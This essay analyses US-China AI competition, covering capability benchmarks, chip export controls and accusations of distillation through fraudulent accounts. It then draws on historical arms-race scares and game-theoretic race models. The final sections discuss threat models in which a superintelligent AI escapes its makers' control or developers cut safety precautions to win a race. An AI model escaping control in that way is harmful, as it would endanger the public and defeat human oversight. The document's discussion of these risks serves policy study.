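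A model can rank near the top overall and still be weak in the area that worries officials most. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world for general ability on Artificial Analysis's index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). British and American testers tested its hacking ability the same month. K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on those tasks overall, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the leading American models' average at 76.2%. By mid-September, K3 had fallen to ninth in the general ranking.

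### When the gap is a percentage

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% is the gap between LiveBench scores of 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. By the same scores, DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more marks than Anthropic's. An official can't work out from either percentage how long DeepSeek would need to catch up, and percentage gaps tend to shrink as the leading scores approach 100. The analyst, Robert Lea, cautioned that such rankings shift, but four days later *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reported the 3% gap as the lowest on record.

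Stanford's 2.7% may instead reflect users' preferences. The Index's 2025 edition compared the two countries by users' votes on Chatbot Arena. If the 2026 figure also comes from there, it amounts to about 40 points on a score of around 1,500, which would mean that users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Users don't always prefer the most capable model, so relying on their votes could also explain why the Index has the two countries trading the lead since early 2025, while Epoch finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

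Tom's Hardware reports that by late November the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model scored 47. In June, Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 were nine points apart. Some of the change may be due to new tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the scores are not enough to conclude that the gap in capability doubled.

### Price, use and computing power

For many customers, a cheap model that is a few months behind is the better buy. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The price gap can be much larger against the strongest American models. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated corporate network cost $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus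 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro, although that helps only if some of them get far enough.

The gap may matter little to people defending software, because an attack built with a Chinese model would be just as dangerous if American models were two years ahead. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

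Chinese models can do much more paid work than they could when DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors in January 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, which is surely an exaggeration, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Even if the lag stays at six or seven months, Chinese models can become good enough for a large new group of customers.

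Officials also hear about China's engineers, electricity and data, but Qian argues that people mistake these resources for capabilities. For example, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers can't turn it into AI without advanced chips.

China is furthest behind in chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations per second, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's Rubin can do 50 quadrillion. Rubin also has twice the memory and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast. Huawei could make up some of the difference by linking many more chips together, if it can manufacture enough of them.

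### The dispute over chip exports

Nvidia argued for years that export controls were failing. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% and that the controls had spurred Chinese competitors. Nvidia argued that if Chinese developers kept using its chips and software, the United States would keep some influence over them and Huawei would have less money for research. In November 2025 Huang told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. Nvidia then published a softer statement in which he said China was "nanoseconds" behind the United States.

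Anthropic argues that chips are the main constraint on Chinese developers, so selling them more chips would give away the American lead. In January 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is exaggerated, since companies also use these chips for advertising and customer service, but Anthropic's argument fits the evidence on chips fairly well.

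Much of the disagreement comes down to how many chips Huawei can make. If it could soon supply the whole country, the controls would cost Nvidia sales and do little to slow China. Official estimates have varied widely:

- In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who was in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year.
- In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that White House officials thought Huawei could make a few million in 2026. This was part of their case for letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

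The estimates are for different years, but a tenfold increase in one year would be extraordinary. Chip counts can also mislead because Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two pieces of silicon, called dies, and some forecasts count dies while others count finished chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations compared total computing power instead. He estimated that Huawei's 2025 output would provide about 5% as much as Nvidia's, falling to about 2% by 2027. McGuire had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, which imposed the controls, so his reputation was at stake too.

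China then made the dispute partly irrelevant by turning away the H200. The White House had approved the sales in December 2025 in return for a 25% tariff. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in its third quarter, but that around 600,000 chips were stuck in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Beijing may have been confident in Huawei, or willing to accept slower AI progress to give Huawei customers. The second explanation seems more likely to me because Z.ai has reportedly delayed models for lack of advanced chips.

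Nvidia's position changed quickly after that. Its board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November and made the finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. The company gave no reason in its filing or press release, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). On 16 November the government barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The next day Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, but did not explain why. The board also created a committee on national security and export controls, and its chair said it did not intend to bring Huang back, according to Tao and Chi's *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (2026).

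The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Kress said the rules would not affect total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, Nvidia has much less to lose from the controls than its earlier campaign suggested, at least while demand exceeds supply.

The Commerce Department halted an investigation of Megaspeed and passed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia representatives contacted Commerce officials, according to a New York Times report cited in Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. This suggests that officials may have been discussing an export case with a company whose sales depended on it, though the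 order of events doesn't prove that Nvidia caused the transfer.

### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

American developers say that Chinese companies keep up despite having fewer chips by using distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to distil theirs.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but published none of it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had identified the companies partly from internet addresses and account data. Anthropic also argued that the findings strengthened the case for chip controls, which it already supported.

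Outsiders can't check the account logs, but they can judge whether the numbers are large enough to matter. Anthropic attributes about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share is tiny compared with the trillions of words in a model's initial training, but less so compared with the roughly 800,000 examples it used in a late stage of training R1. Based on Anthropic's figures, distillation plausibly helped DeepSeek but was hardly the main source of its ability.

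The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a similar accusation against Chinese developers. The agencies may have their own intelligence, in which case their accusation would be independent corroboration. But if they relied mainly on the companies' logs, they would be repeating the same evidence, though readers may trust it more coming from them.

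Several Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its 2025 paper in Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it conceded that the web pages used in training contained some AI-written text. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation for that model is that Z.ai is very good at its job, but a skilled developer can also distil.

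American developers have since made distillation harder. If Chinese companies depend on it, they should eventually fall further behind. Tom's Hardware reports that this may be happening, and that DeepSeek is struggling with the new defences. But Chinese developers were losing access to rented Nvidia chips in the same period, so it would be hard to tell which change slowed them down.

### Where opposing interests helped

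Outsiders can measure China's lag best for released open-weight models, because they can download models such as V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 and test them without the developer's help. Most careful estimates put such models four to eight months behind, depending on the task. Estimates of Huawei's output and of the effect of distillation are much weaker, and nobody outside the Chinese companies can test the models they haven't released.

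Anthropic and Nvidia had strong reasons to correct each other, but the good measurements came mostly from government testers and Epoch. Huang's claim that China was "nanoseconds" behind was a slogan, while Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months was specific enough to check and is close to Epoch's long-run average of seven months.

In April 2025 Anthropic said that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed this as "tall tales". That December, federal prosecutors announced they had uncovered a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The case didn't confirm the hiding methods Anthropic had described, but it gave officials evidence of large-scale smuggling that was independent of both companies.

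## Earlier arms races in which false alarms came from interested parties

British and American officials badly overestimated a rival's weapons in 1909, in the mid-1950s and between 1957 and 1961. Each time, some of the people who raised the alarm stood to gain from it, much as AI companies may gain when officials believe China is close behind.

| Alarm | Forecast | What the rival had |
|---|---|---|
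| **Naval scare** | 17 German dreadnoughts by spring 1912, possibly 21 | 10 |
| **Bomber gap** | As many as 800 Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| **Missile gap** | 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962 | About four in September 1961 |

### The naval scare of 1909

Dreadnoughts were a new type of battleship, so much stronger than older ones that navies began to compare themselves by how many dreadnoughts they had. In late 1908 the British government heard that Germany had secretly ordered some ahead of its published programme.

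The best-known informant was Herbert Hall Mulliner, who managed Coventry Ordnance Works, a maker of naval guns and gun mountings. From May 1906 he told officials that Krupp, the main supplier of heavy guns to the German navy, was greatly expanding its Essen factory. His firm needed work. An MP told Parliament in July 1909 that the firm had received no orders for heavy gun mountings and that much valuable plant was idle (Hansard, 1909).

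The Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, saw the problem at once. One of its officers wrote on Mulliner's letter that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source is desirable". Seligmann shows in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that the Admiralty had its own reports on Krupp, some from naval attachés who had toured the works. The attachés also supplied the first reports of early German orders.

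To check those reports, however, the Admiralty turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and a senior manager at Vickers, another arms maker, which built warships and would also profit from a larger fleet. In February 1909 he went to Danzig, where a shipyard refused to let him in. He walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship whose contract was not due until April. He also reported that a Hamburg yard had laid down no extra warships, which a man interested only in selling ships might have left out. Seligmann presumes that officials trusted Dawson because of his naval background, but Vickers still had a commercial interest in what he reported.

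Germany's published programme would have given it 13 dreadnoughts by spring 1912, compared with 18 for Britain. The Admiralty now expected 17 and thought 21 possible. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, told Parliament that Germany might have 25 by July 1912, according to The Spectator (1909).

Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, asked for six new dreadnoughts. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, who wanted to spend less, offered four. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", "we finally compromised on eight", as Churchill puts it in *The World Crisis* (Project Gutenberg text). When McKenna confirmed the last four in July, he cited new Italian and Austrian battleships as well as Germany, according to Hansard.

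Mulliner wrote that his interviews with ministers had led the government to accept his conclusions, the Gisborne Times (1909) reported. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, a campaign group's account, also says that his meeting with the prime minister on 3 March had a profound effect on policy. This is doubtful, because the navy's senior officers had signed a joint warning about German shipbuilding on 15 January, almost seven weeks earlier, according to Seligmann's article. Coventry got a conditional order for gun mountings that August, but Arming All Sides says the firm first had to part with Mulliner because the government did not want to appear to reward his lobbying.

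The rumour of early orders was true. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, admitted in March 1909 that he had promised contracts for two ships several months early. He said he did it to get a better price, and that the ships would take as long to build as usual. They did, and Germany had ten dreadnoughts by spring 1912 (Arming All Sides says nine). German yards took 36 to 40 months to finish a battleship, partly because the navy made hasty design changes and its armour supplier delivered late. The head of British naval intelligence had thought they could do it in little more than two years.

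British officials did not believe Tirpitz because he had earlier denied ordering ships ahead of schedule. Britain eventually learned that the forecast was wrong, since a country can't hide finished battleships for long. By then it had ordered the eight ships, five of which were not ready until after 1912, the year they were meant for. Churchill was later glad to have them. He wrote that he had been right about the figures for 1912 but wrong about the larger danger, because Germany was in fact building a powerful navy.

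### The article meant for *Le Figaro*

At around the same time, the German arms firm Deutsche Waffen- und Munitionsfabriken appears to have tried something more dishonest. It wrote to its agent in Paris and asked him to get an article into *Le Figaro* saying that the French army was speeding up its purchases of machine guns and doubling its order. German newspapers could then repeat the news, and the German army would want more machine guns too.

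Writers on the arms trade usually date this episode to 1907, but it became public only in April 1913, when the socialist politician Karl Liebknecht raised it in the Reichstag, the German parliament. The socialist newspaper *Vorwärts* then printed the letter, according to a 1913 report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The Spectator also mentioned the "old letter" that spring. The Reichstag's index, in the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Rüstungsindustrie, Waffen- und Munitionsfabriken*, lists several debates about the episode and links it to a Herr von Gontard.

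The letter is therefore fairly well documented, but the rest of the story is not. The report in Papers Past places the affair three years before 1913, so in 1910. According to a later entry in the Reichstag index, the letter was sent to a Herr von Brandenstein and went no further, though the index only summarizes what speakers claimed. The letter is good evidence that an arms firm was willing to invent a foreign threat, but it is no evidence that the German army bought more guns as a result.

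### The bomber gap

In 1955 the Soviet government wanted to look stronger than it was, so it showed off a new long-range jet bomber, which NATO called the Bison. By the usual account, ten Bisons flew over an air display near Moscow in July, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so American observers counted 28.

The US Air Force, whose analysts produced some of the highest estimates, also stood to gain from them, because it was competing with the Army and Navy for money and wanted more B-52 bombers. Boeing, which built the B-52, stood to gain too, but seems to have done little to start the alarm.

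Analysts estimated how many bombers Soviet factories could build and assumed they would build that many. The Admiralty had made a similar mistake about German shipyards. Some forecasts reached 800 heavy bombers by about 1960. In 1956 Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, held hearings on the subject. Congress then gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower, a Republican, had requested.

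The Soviet Union had built fewer than 200 heavy bombers by 1960 and put more of its effort into missiles. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the country in July 1956, and their early photographs of nine bomber bases showed no Bison bombers. CIA economists also lowered their estimates of Soviet factory output. But Congress had already voted for the money, and Eisenhower would not publish the photographs because the flights were secret.

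### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. These achievements made Soviet boasts harder to dismiss, and boasting about missiles was much cheaper than building them. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year, though he had almost none ready to fire.

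This time an arms company executive, Thomas Lanphier, helped raise the alarm. He worked for Convair, which was building America's Atlas missile, and had previously worked for Symington at the Air Force. In August 1958 Symington took him to the director of the CIA, and the two men argued that the official estimates of Soviet missiles were too low. Convair would have sold more missiles if they had prevailed. Symington was also a likely candidate for president. The Air Force, which again gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy, would operate most of the new American missiles.

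The official estimate that month, already high, was that the Soviets would probably have their first ten missiles in 1959 and could have 500 two or three years later. Symington predicted 3,000.

In November 1957 an advisory panel proposed about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, much of it on fallout shelters. One of the panel's leaders, Robert Sprague, owned a large stake in an electronics company that sold to the military. Eisenhower sped up the missile programme but turned down most of the panel's plan. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won the presidency. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, and the White House quickly disowned the remark. That spring, Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman missiles.

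U-2 pilots had found hardly any deployed Soviet missiles, but they had photographed only part of the country, and the flights ended after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960. The first film that the United States recovered from its Corona satellites, in August 1960, covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Over the next year analysts searched satellite photographs of the places where the Soviets were most likely to put missiles, such as along railway lines. In June 1961 they estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. In September they cut that to between 10 and 25, which was still more than the actual number of about four.

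### How much the arms makers were to blame

Historians of the Cold War bomber and missile gaps generally put more weight on the Air Force, the Democrats' search for an election issue and Soviet boasting than on companies. The Soviet case supports their view, though only in part. The Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons without private arms firms, but managers of state factories and design bureaus can also want bigger budgets.

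Firms and armed services are hard to separate in practice. *Armaments Firms, the State* describes increasingly close collaboration between the Admiralty and Britain's big arms companies before the First World War. Dawson and Lanphier had both worked for the services their companies supplied, and they may have been repeating what their former colleagues already believed.

In 1934, when many Americans believed that arms makers and bankers had drawn the country into the First World War, the US Senate set up a committee under Senator Gerald Nye to investigate the arms industry. Its investigation was the most thorough until then, with 93 hearings and more than 200 witnesses. It found that American firms had bribed foreign officials, divided up markets with foreign competitors and sold weapons to both sides in South American disputes.

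There was also evidence that companies had tried to prevent disarmament. American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend the 1927 naval conference in Geneva, where he worked against an agreement. The conference failed, and Shearer later sued the companies for more money. But Britain and the United States disagreed so strongly about cruisers that the talks might well have failed without him.

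The Nye Committee's report argued that it was dangerous to let interested firms "goad and frighten nations into military activity", but it did not conclude that arms makers had started a war by themselves. The Senate's historians say the committee found little hard evidence of a conspiracy. Critics complained that Nye was looking for villains, and he lost much of his support in early 1936 when he accused the late President Wilson of misleading Congress. The Senate then cut off the committee's funding.

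The committee's evidence was also weak because much of it came from companies' files, which contained salesmen's accounts but much less about why foreign governments had decided to buy. A salesman who told his employer that he had frightened a government into placing an order may have been exaggerating, as Mulliner probably was.

Distrust of arms makers also did harm. The hearings helped build support for the Neutrality Act of 1935, which placed restrictions on selling American arms to any country at war, including victims of aggression. Germany was rearming fast by then, so warnings about it were correct even if they came from people selling weapons.

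Britain held a similar inquiry in 1935 and 1936. The commission unanimously recommended more state control over private arms makers (Arming All Sides, *The Arms Trade on Trial*, 2014). A minister told Parliament that it also considered a state monopoly undesirable (Hansard, 1936). Sir Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, testified that private arms manufacture was less sinister and less powerful than some witnesses claimed (Papers Past, *Arms Commission*). His department depended on these firms, so he too had an interest in the outcome.

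On this evidence, arms makers tried to profit from fear and sometimes tried to create it. They succeeded mainly when an armed service or a political party already wanted to believe them.

### Why public debate did not catch the errors

In a democracy, opponents, journalists and independent experts are supposed to expose false alarms. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann (2004) asks why they did not do so before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. He counts a claim as threat inflation if it goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. He also looks for patterns, such as worst-case claims about several unrelated questions, or a habit of accepting alarming evidence more readily than reassuring evidence.

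Under this definition, a forecast can be wrong without being inflated. Balfour's figure of 25 dreadnoughts looks inflated, because even the Admiralty's worst case was 21. The Admiralty's figure of 17 is harder to judge. Its officers had good evidence of early contracts, and McKenna, whom the prime minister had chosen partly to restrain naval spending, risked his career over the figure. But a departing attaché had told the officers that the German yards were starting early to keep their workers employed, and they seem to have given this little weight. Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, explained that "we must have a large margin against lying". Such a margin is reasonable when a mistake could mean defeat, but a rival who hears about it may want one too.

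Kaufmann thinks debate over Iraq failed largely because the Bush administration controlled the intelligence and could release the parts that helped its case. Officials said, for example, that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Government experts who thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets had much less opportunity to say so in public. Kaufmann also blames the president's authority in foreign policy, a weak response from the press and the opposition, and the fear that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

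In the missile gap, unlike in the Iraq case, the president doubted the alarm and his opponents spread it. Secrecy still made the error hard to correct, because Eisenhower would not reveal the flights that gave him reason for doubt. AI developers are more like the administration in the Iraq case, because they hold much of the secret evidence themselves.

### What made correction possible

In all three cases, the correction came from counting weapons, after arguments about motives had settled nothing. The Admiralty knew that Mulliner was biased, but it could not infer from this how many ships Germany would finish.

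Britain had to wait for the count because it had no reliable way to inspect German shipyards. Germany could have shortened the scare by letting the British naval attaché into the Danzig yard. He applied in August 1908 and again in early 1909, and Germany's refusals made him more suspicious.

The United States found its own way to count bombers and missiles, but a few photographs of empty airfields were better evidence about bombers than about missiles. Bombers need large bases, which the Americans could identify. Missiles could be almost anywhere in an enormous country, so analysts had to search most of the likely places before finding none was good evidence that there were few or none.

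Officials also had to be willing to publish what they found. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that American nuclear forces were much stronger than Soviet ones, which largely ended the public argument. But the spending continued, and the United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

AI models are harder to count than missiles. A satellite can photograph a data centre and help analysts estimate its computing power, but it can't show what a model trained there can do.

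## How a false picture of a rival speeds up a race

When a government overestimates a rival and speeds up in response, the rival has a reason to speed up too. Game theorists have worked out several ways this can happen. They have also found cases in which accurate information makes a race more dangerous.

### A decision that depends on one estimate

Suppose two states are each deciding whether to race or hold back, and each would rather hold back if the other does too. The table shows what one state gets from each combination of choices, where higher numbers are better.

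| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If officials think the other state will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better only if p is above 2/3.

Officials who think there is a 75% chance that the rival will hold back do the same, because holding back is worth 3 and racing is worth 2.75. Then a company tells them that the rival is racing ahead, and they lower their estimate to 60%. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so this fairly small change leads them to race.

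The company could also have led officials to race without saying anything about the rival's plans. The 2/3 threshold depends on how much worse it is to hold back while the rival races than to race too (2 points), and how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone (1 point). If the company persuades officials that holding back while the rival races is worth −2, not 0, the threshold rises to 80%, and officials who are 75% sure the rival will hold back will race. If it persuades them that racing alone is worth 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, racing is then better whatever the rival does, so the officials' estimate of the rival no longer matters.

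### Why the rival's reaction seems to confirm the report

Suppose the report was false and the rival had been holding back. Once the rival sees the first state racing, it gets 0 if it keeps holding back and 2 if it races, so it races too. Each state ends up with 2, when each could have had 4 if both had held back. The officials see the rival racing and conclude that the company was right.

The political scientist Robert Jervis described spirals like this in the 1970s. They are hard for the states involved to recognize because, once a race is under way, a rival that always meant to race looks the same as one that is only reacting. The rival's actions before it had anything to react to are better evidence. For example, Germany signed its early battleship contracts before Britain ordered its eight dreadnoughts, so those contracts, at least, were not a response to the British order.

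Officials can also make the opposite mistake of holding back while the rival races, which gets them 0 when they could have had 2. In this example, they lose as much that way as by starting an unnecessary race, so they can't assume that every alarm is false.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, treat the race narrative as a risk separate from those of an actual race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that racing tends to promote secrecy. That secrecy makes a false picture of a rival harder to correct.

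### An outsider who profits from alarm

In the first example, the company changed what officials believed about the rival. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2012) show that an outsider can start a race even when he knows nothing about the rival and everyone knows what he wants.

Their game has the same structure as the table above, except that the burden of racing varies between states and each government knows only its own. Some governments always race, some never do, and moderates race only if they think the other side is likely to. The outsider knows how the home government feels about racing. He wants it to race and the rival to hold back, but he can only make a public statement, which is cheap talk.

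His alarm sways both governments because he sounds it only when the home government is a wavering moderate, one that would hold back if left alone but would race if frightened. The rival hears the alarm, works out that the home government is about to race, and will usually race too. The home government expects this, so it races.

The outsider's silence also does some harm. The rival infers from it that the home government is not one of the waverers, who would have held back if there had been no outsider. The rival therefore has more reason to expect a race.

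The size of the effect depends on the numbers. Using the payoffs from the first table, and assuming that the cost of racing is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 6 (it was 2 in the first example), the model gives these results:

| | No outsider | Outsider sounds the alarm | Outsider stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How often this happens** | – | 15% | 85% |
| **Home state races** | 33% | 100% | 41% |
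| **Rival races** | 33% | 67% | 37% |

Both states hold back 44% of the time without the outsider, but only 31% of the time with him. Baliga and Sjöström prove that both would be better off without him, however hawkish each state is.

The outsider can't frighten both sides into racing if racing by one makes the other back down. In that case an advocate of restraint has more influence, but the home government backs down and the rival becomes bolder. A hawkish outsider who doesn't know the home government's attitude to racing may also fail when tension is low, since the rival might race while the home government still holds back.

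In the basic model, the outsider is harmless if both governments expect each other to ignore him. He can become harmful if responding toughly makes the rival's leader more popular. For example, an American company's warning could do more damage if Chinese leaders would look weak for ignoring it.

AI companies fit this role only in part. A company that sells to the military gains when its government races, and its lobbyists may know which officials are wavering. Chinese officials could also read Scale AI's newspaper advertisement about an "AI War". But Altman made his claims about a Chinese Manhattan Project in private, so they could only affect the race by changing what American officials believed, as in the first example.

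The outsider in the model also wants the rival to hold back, so he has a reason to stay silent when an alarm would not change the home government's decision. A company might instead gain from a build-up by either side, since a Chinese build-up would help it sell to Washington. It would then sound the alarm every time, and governments that understood this would learn nothing from its alarms.

### When haste costs safety

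Racing may also cause accidents if developers save time by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this.

Each team has a capability, c, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

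In a race between two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, if both capabilities are public, the leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead. If the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, the second team could score 1.4 by taking no precautions, so the leader limits its safety level to 0.1 and accepts a 90% chance of disaster. If the second team's capability were only 0.4, the leader could take full precautions and still win. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance of disaster is 42%.

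If each team knows only its own capability, c, its safety level is c/(2e − e + 1), which here is c/2. A team with a capability of 1.5 therefore accepts a 25% risk whether its rival is close or far behind. The stronger team has an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety level is 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 33%.

If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, both take full precautions, because cutting safety slightly would raise a team's chance of winning by too little to justify the extra risk.

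The table uses the same formulas for other cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first two rows, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge because the leader takes large risks whenever it sees a close rival. With private knowledge, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. In the third row, capability varies less, so even the stronger team is often fairly weak, and public knowledge is safer. Information therefore does not always add to the danger, even within this model.

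Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams' information is accurate. But suppose a leader is ahead by 0.8 and somebody convinces it that the lead is only 0.1. If it follows the same rule, it cuts its safety level from 0.8 to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 90%, so correcting its mistake would make everyone much safer.

If the leader thinks it is ahead by 0.8 but is ahead by only 0.1, learning the truth makes it cut its precautions. Leaving it uninformed might be no safer, though, because a rival that knew the truth could overtake it while taking no precautions.

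### How much luck matters

In that model, the state with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research also involves luck, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds to the model. The higher a parameter called decisiveness, m, the more a lead improves a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1 in the final score, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 88% if m is 20.

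In the paper's main example, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m, which is higher when luck matters less, is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so two states that know they are close have less reason to cut them. A state that knows it is far behind may not compete at all. When luck plays almost no part, knowing that the rival is close encourages both states to take large risks.

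Nobody knows how decisive a race for advanced AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is nearly finished and its developers know what remains to be done. They warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may add to the risk. A company could therefore describe China's AI systems accurately and still speed up a race by exaggerating how soon the winning system will arrive. Exaggerating China's hostility could also speed it up, because in this model of a race more enmity never increases caution and often reduces it.

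Their historical examples illustrate the model more than they test it. They argue that the United States built missiles quickly in the late 1950s because it thought it was behind, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented this by credibly showing what it had. This is plausible, but the model is about skipping precautions on a new technology, while the missile gap mainly led the United States to build more missiles.

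South Africa has been cited as an example of secrecy keeping the peace. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990 without setting off a race. But none of its neighbours was close to building a bomb, so there might not have been a race even without the secrecy.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model of when a state that is behind will use a technology before learning to make it safe. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind waits until it has caught up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the model, a wider gap makes a race safer when hostility is low and more dangerous when it is high. Telling two bitter enemies that one is far ahead might therefore not calm either of them.

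### "The Manhattan Trap"

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the usual argument for racing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. According to this argument, the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, so the United States has to build it before China does.

They reply that the same assumption makes the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence could defeat any army, China and the United States would each have reason to attack the other's project before it was finished. An AI that powerful would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower the rest of their own country.

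They conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint, and illustrate this with a payoff table. Each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (The printed table seems to list the players in reverse order, because read the usual way it contradicts the text.) If p is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p. A state therefore does better by holding back if it is more than about 11% confident that the other will too, compared with 67% in the first example.

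A false report would have to be much more alarming to start this race. But this result depends on the value of 10 that Katzke and Futerman chose to represent how much better restraint would be. An official who thought disaster was unlikely, or that China would cheat on any agreement, would choose different numbers.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how an exaggerated threat could start a race despite these dangers. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. If it put the Chinese threat at only 5%, it would be safer to wait. A rumour about a secret Chinese programme could therefore be enough to make the United States build.

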